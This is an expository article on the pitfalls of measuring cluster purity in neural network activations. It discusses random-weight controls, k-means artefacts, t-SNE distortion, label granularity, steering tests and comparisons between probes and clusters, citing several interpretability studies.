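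*The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) proves that tokens tend to cluster when every layer has the same weights, and that their starting positions determine where the clusters form. In simulations from *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), tokens stayed in a few clusters for a long time. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes how these clusters eventually merge into one, at a speed that depends on how the network normalises its vectors.

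*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) reviews a proof that tokens also converge to a single cluster when they receive nothing from later tokens, as in GPT-2. The proof holds for any way the network compares tokens, as long as it passes on their vectors unchanged. None of these results depends on training.

Experiments in a LessWrong post, *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, suggest that training can even slow the clustering. The post reports the share of token pairs within a prompt with cosine similarity above 0.9. In an untrained version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that applies one block repeatedly, this share reached 1 by about the third layer. In the trained version, it was still near 0 after the usual 12 layers. In an untrained GPT-2 large, the share levelled off at about 0.75, compared with about 0.01 to 0.16 in the trained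 large and XL versions.

Purity can be high even in an untrained network if an analyst treats every token as a point and labels it with the category of its text. When the tokens of each text gather together, the clusters are pure, but this doesn't show that attention groups different texts by category.

When each text is a single point, purity can also be high without training if texts in the same category share words. A random layer tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so these texts can stay close together through several untrained layers. In a related example from vision, Alain and Bengio found that random layers made digits easier for a probe to classify.

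Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that some common scores can miss the effect of training almost completely. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from copies of those models with random weights. A separate language model described what activated each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens activated it. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained networks.

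They also ran a trained network in which each word received a new random input vector every time it occurred. The score fell to near chance, which suggests the score depends heavily on each word having a consistent input vector. The score did not reflect one difference between the features, which was that those in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

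The control that Heap and colleagues used also works for purity, though they didn't measure it. The analyst runs the same inputs through a copy of the network with random weights, clusters the activations in the same way and compares the purity scores. If the trained network scores 0.80 and the random copy 0.75, most of the trained network's score doesn't depend on training.

How the analyst randomises the weights matters. When Heap and colleagues redrew each weight matrix at random with the mean and variance of the trained one, the results were closer to the trained network's than those from its initial weights. Randomising everything except the trained input vectors shows what the later layers add. Comparing each network's best layer is also fairer than comparing their last layers, because an untrained network may lose in its later layers what its early layers preserve.

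### Clusters without gaps

K-means divides any set of points into the requested number of clusters, even if there are no gaps between the points. In *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, Chen and Witten (2022) drew 100 points from a single bell-shaped distribution and used k-means to divide them into three clusters. The cluster centres were well apart, and a standard statistical test found the differences between them significant. Across 2,000 such datasets, the test found significant differences far too often.

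*Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls this "double dipping", because the analyst uses the same data to form the groups and to test whether they differ. Splitting the data in half doesn't solve the problem. Chen and Witten clustered one half and assigned each point in the other half to a cluster by its nearest neighbours. The assignment itself made the new groups differ, so the test still failed.

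The test compares the distance between two centres only with distances that would have led to the same clusters. In one example, the centres were 4.37 apart, and k-means would have produced the same clusters at any distance above 3.59, so the test measures how unusual 4.37 is among those distances. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the approach to more than two clusters.

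Dividing data that has no structure can't by itself raise purity above chance, because k-means doesn't use the labels. But k-means can make a gradual change look like separate groups. In the evenly spaced row of six cars and six buses from earlier, two clusters have a purity of 1, although there is no gap between the categories. The score correctly shows that position predicts the category, but the layer hasn't formed two groups.

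Chen and Witten's test wouldn't reveal this, because the two halves of the row do have different average positions. To look for a gap, an analyst can generate a single bell-shaped cloud with the same overall spread as the activations, cluster it the same way, and compare the silhouette scores. If the real clusters are no better separated than the artificial ones, the analyst has little reason to call them distinct groups.

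K-means can also fail to move away from the partition it starts with. Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, proved that this happens to nearly every starting partition when the data are very noisy and there are far more dimensions than points. The reason is that every point helps to determine the centre of its own cluster and so pulls that centre towards itself. For pure noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions, the average squared distances from a point are

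to the centre of its own cluster: (1 − 1/c) × σ²d

to the centre of another cluster: (1 + 1/c′) × σ²d

where c and c′ are the sizes of the two clusters. A point is therefore usually closer to the centre of its current cluster, even if that cluster is wrong.

The clusters k-means finds can depend on where it starts. This usually lowers purity, because most analysts start it at random. But it can produce perfect purity if someone starts the algorithm from the category averages, perhaps to make the clusters easier to name. Suppose 100 activations are pure noise in 2,048 dimensions, with variance 1 in each dimension, and half have each of two labels. The average squared distance is about 2,007 from a point to its own category average and 2,089 to the other. The difference of 82 has a standard deviation of only about 18, so almost every point stays in its own category's cluster and purity is close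 to 1. With 5,000 points, the average difference is less than 2 and the effect mostly disappears.

Using labels to choose the starting partition is thus even riskier than using them to decide where to cut a tree. Random starts avoid the problem, and reducing the number of dimensions first makes k-means less likely to get stuck. Lederman and colleagues recommend Hartigan's version of k-means, which moves one point at a time and multiplies the two squared distances by c/(c − 1) and c′/(c′ + 1). In the noise example, the multiplied distances are equal on average.

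### Maps that exaggerate gaps

Researchers often show activations on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Well-separated clusters on such a map are not strong support for a high purity score. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that even a perfectly clustered map can come from data with almost no separation between the clusters.

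The proof uses the fact that t-SNE gives the same maps if we add the same number to every squared distance between different points. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. The distances are then 1 and 3, so the silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. If we add 1,000 to every squared distance, the distances become about 31.64 and 31.76, and the silhouette score falls to 0.004. All the points are now nearly the same distance apart, but t-SNE can still draw the two clusters as clearly as before.

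Bergam and colleagues used measurements of 2,638 blood cells to construct an "impostor" dataset. Its clusters were much less separated than the original's, but the maps of the two datasets were almost indistinguishable. Each point's neighbours were in the same order in both datasets, so the map correctly showed which cells were most alike but exaggerated how different the groups were.

Purity can't reveal this exaggeration, even if the analyst clusters the original activations instead of the map. With N points and K clusters, adding a constant A to every squared distance adds A(N − K)/2 to the total that k-means minimises, whatever the partition. The best partition and its purity therefore stay the same. The silhouette score does change, so the analyst should compute it in the original feature space.

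Bergam and colleagues' proof doesn't cover UMAP, but they cite experiments on single-cell data in which UMAP also distorted neighbourhoods and clusters. Simpler methods can also affect the result. GPT-2's scores, for example, differed greatly with and without PCA. If clusters appear only after dimension reduction, the analyst should report that and check whether they persist with different settings.

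### Broad categories

High purity is weak evidence of learned structure if the categories are so broad that many different clusterings would separate them. Suppose a dataset has 100 images of each of four kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. A clustering algorithm forms four clusters, each combining two kinds of animal or two kinds of vehicle. Purity is 1 for the labels "animal" and "vehicle", but only 0.5 for the eight kinds.

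There are three ways to pair the animals and three ways to pair the vehicles, so nine partitions of this type get a perfect score with the broad labels. One might pair cats with dogs, and another might pair cats with fish. We can't tell from the broad score which one the layer produced, or whether the layer separates the kinds within each cluster.

Merging categories never lowers purity, because the merged category has at least as many points in each cluster as either of its parts. If we relabel the buses and trucks in the 60-vehicle example as "heavy vehicles", the clusters' majority labels match 18 + 21 + 11 = 50 points instead of 45. Purity rises from 0.75 to 0.83 although the clusters are the same. The majority floor also rises, from 0.33 to 0.67, so rescaled purity falls from 0.625 to 0.50. Rescaling wouldn't help in the example with animals and vehicles, where purity is 1 and the floor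 is 0.50, because rescaled purity is also 1.

As a control, the analyst can score the same clusters with finer labels, allowing for the maximum purity possible with that number of clusters. The analyst can also cluster only the animals and check whether the layer still separates kinds of animal. High purity on broad categories is also more likely to come from word statistics, since Nava and Wyart found that these statistics separate broad categories before finer ones.

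Rizwan and colleagues tested two models trained specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together. Both were almost perfect when the distractor was about a different person or place, but did much worse when it described the same objects with a different attribute or relation, such as a motorcycle parked outside a building instead of inside. Clusters of these embeddings could therefore have high purity when labeled by the subject of a sentence but low purity when labeled by what the sentence says about it.

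### Groups that the network doesn't use

Even if training produced the clusters, the network's output may not depend on them. To test this, researchers can delete the direction that separates two clusters, as in the bracket-matching networks, or push an activation from one cluster towards the other (steering). If the output depends on the clusters, it should change in a way that fits the category, and random changes of the same size should not have the same effect.

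Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B along the line between the average activations for two types of reasoning. Their measure of recovered accuracy was 40.0%, compared with 31.7% for random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one (p = 0.286). This result gives no evidence that the model uses the three groups to choose how to reason, and only weak evidence that it doesn't, because even a direction that beat all 20 random ones would have had a p-value of 0.048.

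Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found a clearer gap between selectivity and causal effect. They looked for single neurons in language models that responded strongly to one concept, such as Paris. When they forced the most selective neurons to stay active, the output got worse but the concept didn't appear. They then calculated the average activation for sentences about the concept, subtracted the average for neutral sentences, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations. This steered a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower, and the text remained fluent.

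To pass the test, the direction had to make words for the target more likely relative to words for a similar concept, such as Tokyo. The direction for the similar concept had to do the opposite, and random directions had to have no such effect. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, between 71% and 100% of the 24 concepts passed. A neuron can therefore indicate a concept well without being an effective way to control it. The same could be true of a pure cluster, since purity also measures only how well activations and categories match.

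Part of the neurons' selectivity was an artefact of choosing the most selective ones. In one representative model, the difference between a neuron's response to its concept and to other inputs was about 6 standard deviations in the data used to select it, but only about 2 in new data. In the new data, some neurons were less selective than neurons chosen for made-up concepts.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes sparse autoencoder features that track a concept in the input from those that promote it in the output. The input features were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Labels in a purity calculation usually describe the input, so a high score may mostly reflect input features.

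Clusters can also form at the point where a network determines its answer. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) gave five language models multiple-choice science questions and ran k-means with four clusters on the last token's activations. From one layer to the next, the adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the correct answer letters jumped from 0.08–0.31 to 0.39–0.88, depending on the model. The activations also became concentrated in fewer directions there.

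When Coskun and colleagues spread the activations more evenly at the second of these layers, the clusters became less distinct and the models answered fewer questions correctly. This is better evidence than the clusters alone, but spreading out the activations changes much more than the clusters, and those other changes could also have reduced accuracy.

A network may use a category even when an intervention on it has no effect. In a small language model studied in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), some units distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Disabling one of these units barely changed the predictions, because many others carried the same information. The paper recommends deleting the whole direction instead, which removes the information from all the units at once.

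Suppressing or activating enough selective units sometimes changes a network's behavior as expected. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a network whose units are arranged on a sheet so that those with similar responses lie close together. Suppressing the 10% of units in its vision component that were most selective for faces impaired face recognition, and activating face-selective units made the network more likely to report a face whatever the image showed.

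## When is purity low although the network represents the category?

Purity is low when the clusters reflect a difference between the inputs other than the category, even if the activations clearly distinguish the category. Clustering algorithms separate points by their largest differences, and a category may account for only a small part of those differences. Purity can also be low because of the labels, for example when one label covers several unlike things.

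### A perfect probe with useless clusters

A constructed example shows how much the results of a linear probe and a clustering algorithm can differ. A layer produces two numbers for each of 100 photographs. The first depends on the lighting and the second on the vehicle shown.

| Images | Number | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Cars by day | 25 | (10, 1) |
| Buses by day | 25 | (10, −1) |
| Cars at night | 25 | (−10, 1) |
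| Buses at night | 25 | (−10, −1) |

A probe that labels an image "car" when its second number is above zero, and "bus" otherwise, classifies every image correctly. K-means with two clusters separates day from night instead, because that gives a smaller total squared distance between the points and their centres. The centres are then (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and every point is at distance 1 from its centre, for a total of 100. Separating cars from buses would put the centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1), with every point at distance 10 from its centre, for a total of 10,000.

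Each cluster in the better solution has 25 cars and 25 buses, so purity is 50/100 = 0.50. This is the majority floor and slightly below the chance purity of about 0.54.

Some runs of k-means do separate the cars from the buses. If the algorithm starts from two randomly chosen images, about a quarter of runs begin with a car and a bus in the same light. These runs stop at a local minimum with all the cars in one cluster and all the buses in the other, which gives a purity of 1. But an analyst who keeps the run with the smallest total squared distance from images to their cluster centers will discard them.

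With four clusters, each combination of light and vehicle gets its own cluster, so purity is 1 and inverse purity is 0.50. Four clusters are enough because light is the only other property that varies, and it has two values. With ten two-valued properties that all vary more than the vehicle does, k-means could need 2,048 clusters to separate every car from every bus.

Preparing the data differently can help or hurt. Keeping only the direction in which the points vary most would discard the second number, and then even the probe would be right only half the time. Dividing each number by its standard deviation would turn the activations into the corners of a square. The two ways of splitting them would then have equal totals, so the result would depend on the starting positions.

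Trained networks can have a similar imbalance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that made two yes-or-no decisions from the same layer, one based on an easy feature of the input and one on a hard feature. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the layer's variance and the hard one for only about 5%, although the final step used both in the same way.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network learned easy features and a hard one, whether a sum was odd or even. Maps of its activations showed clusters for both kinds of feature when there were few easy features, but with four, the hard feature was difficult to see unless the researchers marked it on the map. The network could still use the hard feature. Its predictions of that feature held up well when the researchers deleted the directions with the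 most variance, because the easy feature filled those directions.

Analysts who reduce dimensions before clustering usually keep the directions with the most variance. This helped with GPT-2's activations, but in a network like the one with the odd and even sums, it could remove all information about the category.

### Twenty-eight emotions

The most detailed comparison of probes and clusters on the same activations is *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026). It uses 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. It also groups these 28 labels into seven broader families, such as fear and joy, and into four sentiments: positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral.

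They asked seven language models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters to identify the emotion in each comment, and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt. They ran k-means on these activations at every layer. They also trained linear probes at the layer where the clusters best matched the 28 emotions, and tested the probes on comments held back from training.

The probe score in the table is the F1 score averaged over labels, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. The cluster score is adjusted mutual information (AMI), where 0 means the clusters match the labels no better than chance. The last column gives the number of clusters at which AMI reached 95% of its peak.

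| Labels | Probe, all seven models | Probe, Llama 3.2 1B | Cluster AMI, Llama 3.2 1B | Clusters needed, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions | 0.36–0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 13–17 |
| 7 families | 0.51–0.56 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 3–6 |
| 4 sentiments | 0.62–0.65 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 2–4 |

Across the seven models, AMI for the 28 emotions peaked between 0.17 and 0.21, which is weak agreement but clearly above chance. The probes did much better than answering "neutral" every time, which would give an F1 of only about 0.02. But they were far from perfect, so the gap between probes and clusters is less extreme than in the example with cars and buses. Because F1 and AMI are on different scales, the difference between an F1 of 0.38 and an AMI of 0.17 doesn't measure how much of the information the clusters missed.

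Iyer and colleagues did not report purity, and it would have been hard to interpret. Neutral comments make up 35% of the data, so purity for the 28 labels would have been at least 0.35 no matter how poor the clusters were.

The clusters followed whether an emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. When Iyer and colleagues tried every number of clusters from 2 to 35, the silhouette score was highest at two in all seven models. Among positive and negative comments, the two clusters matched the sentiment with a balanced accuracy of 0.78 to 0.84, where chance is 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive comments and the share of negative comments in the right cluster. With equal numbers of each, it would equal purity, so these two clusters would have high purity when scored against two sentiment labels but low purity against 28 emotion labels. Neutral and ambiguous comments did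 not fit the split neatly.

The clusters also partly reflected finer distinctions. With 28 clusters, two comments with the same emotion label shared a cluster 14% to 18% of the time on average. The average was 5% to 6% for different emotions in the same family and about 3% for emotions in different families. Fear and nervousness were one of the three pairs most often clustered together in every model.

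The researchers call this pattern "overcompression", meaning that broad differences organise the activations more strongly than fine ones do. The two-cluster result supports this well. The last column of the table is weaker support, because AMI penalises clusters beyond those that the labels can use, so a set of four labels will tend to peak with few clusters whether or not there is overcompression. The averages for the 28 emotions spread over the equivalent of 8 to 12 dimensions, so the activations were not simply arranged along a line from bad to good.

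The probes chose among all 28 labels at once, so a reasonable overall score doesn't show that a flat boundary can separate fear from nervousness. Only 85 comments had the label "nervousness", and the people who labelled the data often disagreed about it.

AMI also depended heavily on the choice of activation. In Llama 3.2 1B, AMI for the 28 emotions was 0.17 at the end of the prompt, but only 0.045 when the researchers averaged the activations over the comment's tokens. Without the instruction to identify the emotion, AMI was 0.11. An analyst who had tried only the average might have concluded that the model hardly groups comments by emotion.

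### Separable topics, grammar and meaning

Flat boundaries often separate a language model's activations for texts on different topics. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models the abstracts of scientific papers from six fields, including physics, mathematics and computer science. They recorded the last token's activation at every layer and looked for a flat boundary between each of the 15 pairs of fields. Most pairs were perfectly separable, especially in the later layers. The usual exception was the pair of computer science and electrical engineering.

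To test whether separability depended on technical vocabulary, the researchers masked the rarest words first and then increasingly common ones. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a masking threshold of 10%. The other pairs remained highly separable up to 50% or 60%, so a few distinctive keywords can't explain their separability.

Perfect separation is less impressive when activations have many dimensions. If we randomly label N points in d dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate the two labels when N is less than about 2d. Saglam and colleagues left out two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts for a similar reason. But the largest model they tested has 5,120 dimensions, so a flat boundary could usually separate even 9,000 randomly labelled abstracts. This may also partly explain why larger models separated more pairs. The problem disappears if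 the researcher tests the boundary on new abstracts, and it is much smaller for the smallest GPT-2, which has only 768 dimensions.

The paper describes the fields as "linearly separable clusters", but something other than the category could easily dominate the clusters, as with the cars and buses in the photographs. The researchers added a sentence to exam questions asking the model to reason step by step. Flat boundaries separated prompts with this sentence from those without it even more reliably than they separated scientific fields. K-means on a mixture of both kinds of prompt might therefore group them by whether they contain the sentence, which would give a low purity for subject.

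Probes also have a limitation when categories are easy to separate. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* points out that once a probe's accuracy has levelled off, it no longer distinguishes between the later layers. Cluster scores can still differ between them.

Clusters might also follow grammar instead of meaning. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied both properties in DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. To study grammar, they paired about 2,000 sentences with others that had the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired sentences with paraphrases to study meaning.

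The researchers then checked whether sentences that were close neighbours in one half of the pairs had partners that were close neighbours in the other half. The score is 0 if the two halves are unrelated and 1 if the nearest neighbours always correspond. When they joined the activations of the last few tokens end to end, the score for grammar was above 0.7 in every layer. Averaging the activations instead lowered the score for grammar but raised it for meaning, probably because an average discards word order. Analysts who cluster averaged activations therefore favour meaning over grammar, perhaps unintentionally.

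Acevedo and colleagues could also remove much of either property with simple arithmetic. To isolate a sentence's meaning, they averaged the activations of its translations into six languages, which share the meaning but little of the wording. If X is the sentence's activation and T is this average, the activation without the meaning is

X − (X·T / |T|²) T

This removes X's component along T. It made paraphrases much less similar but hardly affected the similarity in grammar. Averaging sentences with the same parts of speech gave a direction for grammar, and removing that direction had a stronger effect on meaning. The two properties are therefore only partly separate in the activations.

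A related step would raise purity in the constructed example. If we subtract the average day activation from the day images and the average night activation from the night images, all cars end up at (0, 1) and all buses at (0, −1), and k-means separates them perfectly. This works because cars and buses are equally common by day and at night. If all the cars had been photographed by day and all the buses at night, the subtraction would leave every image at (0, 0).

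### Clusters that match something else

Categories chosen by people need not correspond to groups of nearby points. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) gives two simple examples. In the first, the points of a single category form two distant groups, which an algorithm should separate. This doesn't lower purity if there are enough clusters. In the second, two categories form one dense group, which an algorithm should keep together. This lowers purity even though the algorithm has grouped the points correctly.

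*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) gives an example with six labels whose points seemed to form only three groups. A Gaussian mixture with three clusters matched the visible groups much better than the labels did. If six equally common labels form three groups of two, purity with three clusters is at most 0.50, whichever clustering algorithm is used.

Examining clusters without fixed labels can show what their members have in common. A 2026 experiment did this with activations from layer 20 of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, treating each token as a point. K-means first formed 64 clusters, and repeatedly splitting these in two produced 2,048. Some of the first 64 corresponded to parts of speech, such as verbs and adjectives, and others to subjects, such as place names and biomedical terms. Several of the smallest clusters contained the word "in": one after verbs, one in medical text and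 one at the start of sentences.

A second language model then judged whether the clusters were coherent. In each of 500 trials, it was given 20 snippets of text from one cluster and 20 decoys, each from a different cluster, and had to pick the real set. Its accuracy was about 97%, compared with 50% for guessing, but only about 79% when the real set came from a single feature of a sparse autoencoder.

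The judge's success shows that clusters can have low purity for a chosen set of labels without being arbitrary. A cluster of "in" at the start of sentences would probably be very mixed if scored by document topic, yet anyone could see what its members share. The test makes the clusters look somewhat better than they are. Each of the 64 had about 161,000 examples, and the judge saw only the 20 closest to the centre, so the result is weak evidence about the rest. The autoencoder features had only about 39 examples each, which makes the comparison with them unfair. The snippets also marked the token, so a cluster of one repeated word would have been easy to recognise.

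Replacing an activation with one pointing towards a cluster's centre also changed what the model wrote. The model normally continued "import java" with the name of a Java library. When the researcher replaced the last activation with one pointing towards the centre of a cluster for "org", the model continued as if the prompt had ended in "org". This is direct evidence that the model's output can depend on what such a cluster captures, although it comes from two illustrative cases.

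In other experiments, the clusters are harder to interpret. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They averaged the activations in each sentence of its written reasoning and used k-means to group these averages into 12 clusters. Separately, they had each sentence labelled by function, such as reading the grid, working out a move or stating an answer.

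Normalised mutual information between the clusters and these labels was only 0.131, so the researchers refer to the clusters by number instead of naming them after kinds of reasoning. Having more clusters than labels lowers this score, but not nearly this far. If each of four equally common labels were divided evenly among three clusters containing only that label, the score would be 0.72. Errors in the labels may account for some of the gap, since gpt-oss-20b assigned them. In a check against labels from the researchers, it was right for 91% of the sentences it had marked as conclusions, but for only 32% of those it had marked as checking.

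The clusters were nevertheless related to the model's decisions in a way that agreement with the chosen labels does not measure. Okcu and colleagues made the model answer at many points in its reasoning to find the moment after which its preferred move no longer changed. Cluster 10 contained 14.0% of the sentences at that moment, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same pieces of reasoning. It was also about 1.6 times as common as expected where the preferred move changed, whether for better or worse.

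However, the 12 k-means clusters may be convenient divisions of a continuous cloud of points rather than distinct groups. A different algorithm, which leaves points outside dense regions unassigned, left out 77% of the sentences.

### Near cars, distant cars and faulty labels

A category can also contain smaller groups that have no labels of their own. When Mikriukov and colleagues clustered only the embeddings of cars, they found separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars in both object detectors, but only for near and middle-distance cars in the four classifiers. They suggest that this is because the classifiers had trained on pictures dominated by one object, and because their deeper layers have too coarse a grid to capture small objects. Embeddings of people formed groups by activity, such as tennis, skiing and surfing.

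Such sub-concepts lower purity only if they cause items from different categories to share a cluster. For example, a dataset might contain 30 near cars, 10 distant cars, 30 near buses and 10 distant buses. If each group gets its own cluster, purity is 1. If there are three clusters and the distant vehicles share one, purity is (30 + 30 + 10)/80, or 0.88. With two clusters, one for near vehicles and one for distant ones, it falls to 0.50. The layer could be the same in all three cases.

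*Converge to Surprise* (2026), which presents a network trained to cluster images without labels, has examples of divisions that leave purity high and divisions that can lower it. In one run on handwritten digits, the network formed 11 clusters because it divided the zeros into two. Each cluster still consisted almost entirely of one digit, so the extra division did not lower purity. On pictures of clothing, the network separated bags with a visible handle from bags without one, which does not lower purity either. But it also divided upper-body clothing into patterned and plain. If the labels distinguish shirts from pullovers, a cluster of patterned clothes will mix them, which lowers purity. Some of the clothing clusters did mix categories.

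Labelling errors limit the purity that any network can reach. In Mikriukov and colleagues' data, for example, a region labelled as both car and truck has two embeddings, which will almost always fall in the same cluster. At most one of them can match the cluster's name, so D such pairs among N points limit purity to about 1 − D/N. Fifty pairs among the 3,212 COCO embeddings would lower the maximum only to 0.98, so double labels are unlikely to explain scores of 0.2 or 0.3.

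An overly broad label is a different problem. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest dividing "truck" into vans, pickups and articulated lorries. That would make the clusters easier to interpret, but dividing a category can't raise purity if the clusters stay the same. If the six trucks in the car cluster of the 60-vehicle example were all vans, relabelling them "vans" would leave purity at 0.75.

Counting those vans as cars would raise purity to 51/60, or 0.85. But an analyst who changes labels after seeing the clusters can make almost any partition look good. A fairer check is to show the disputed images to annotators who haven't seen the clusters and change only the labels they reject.
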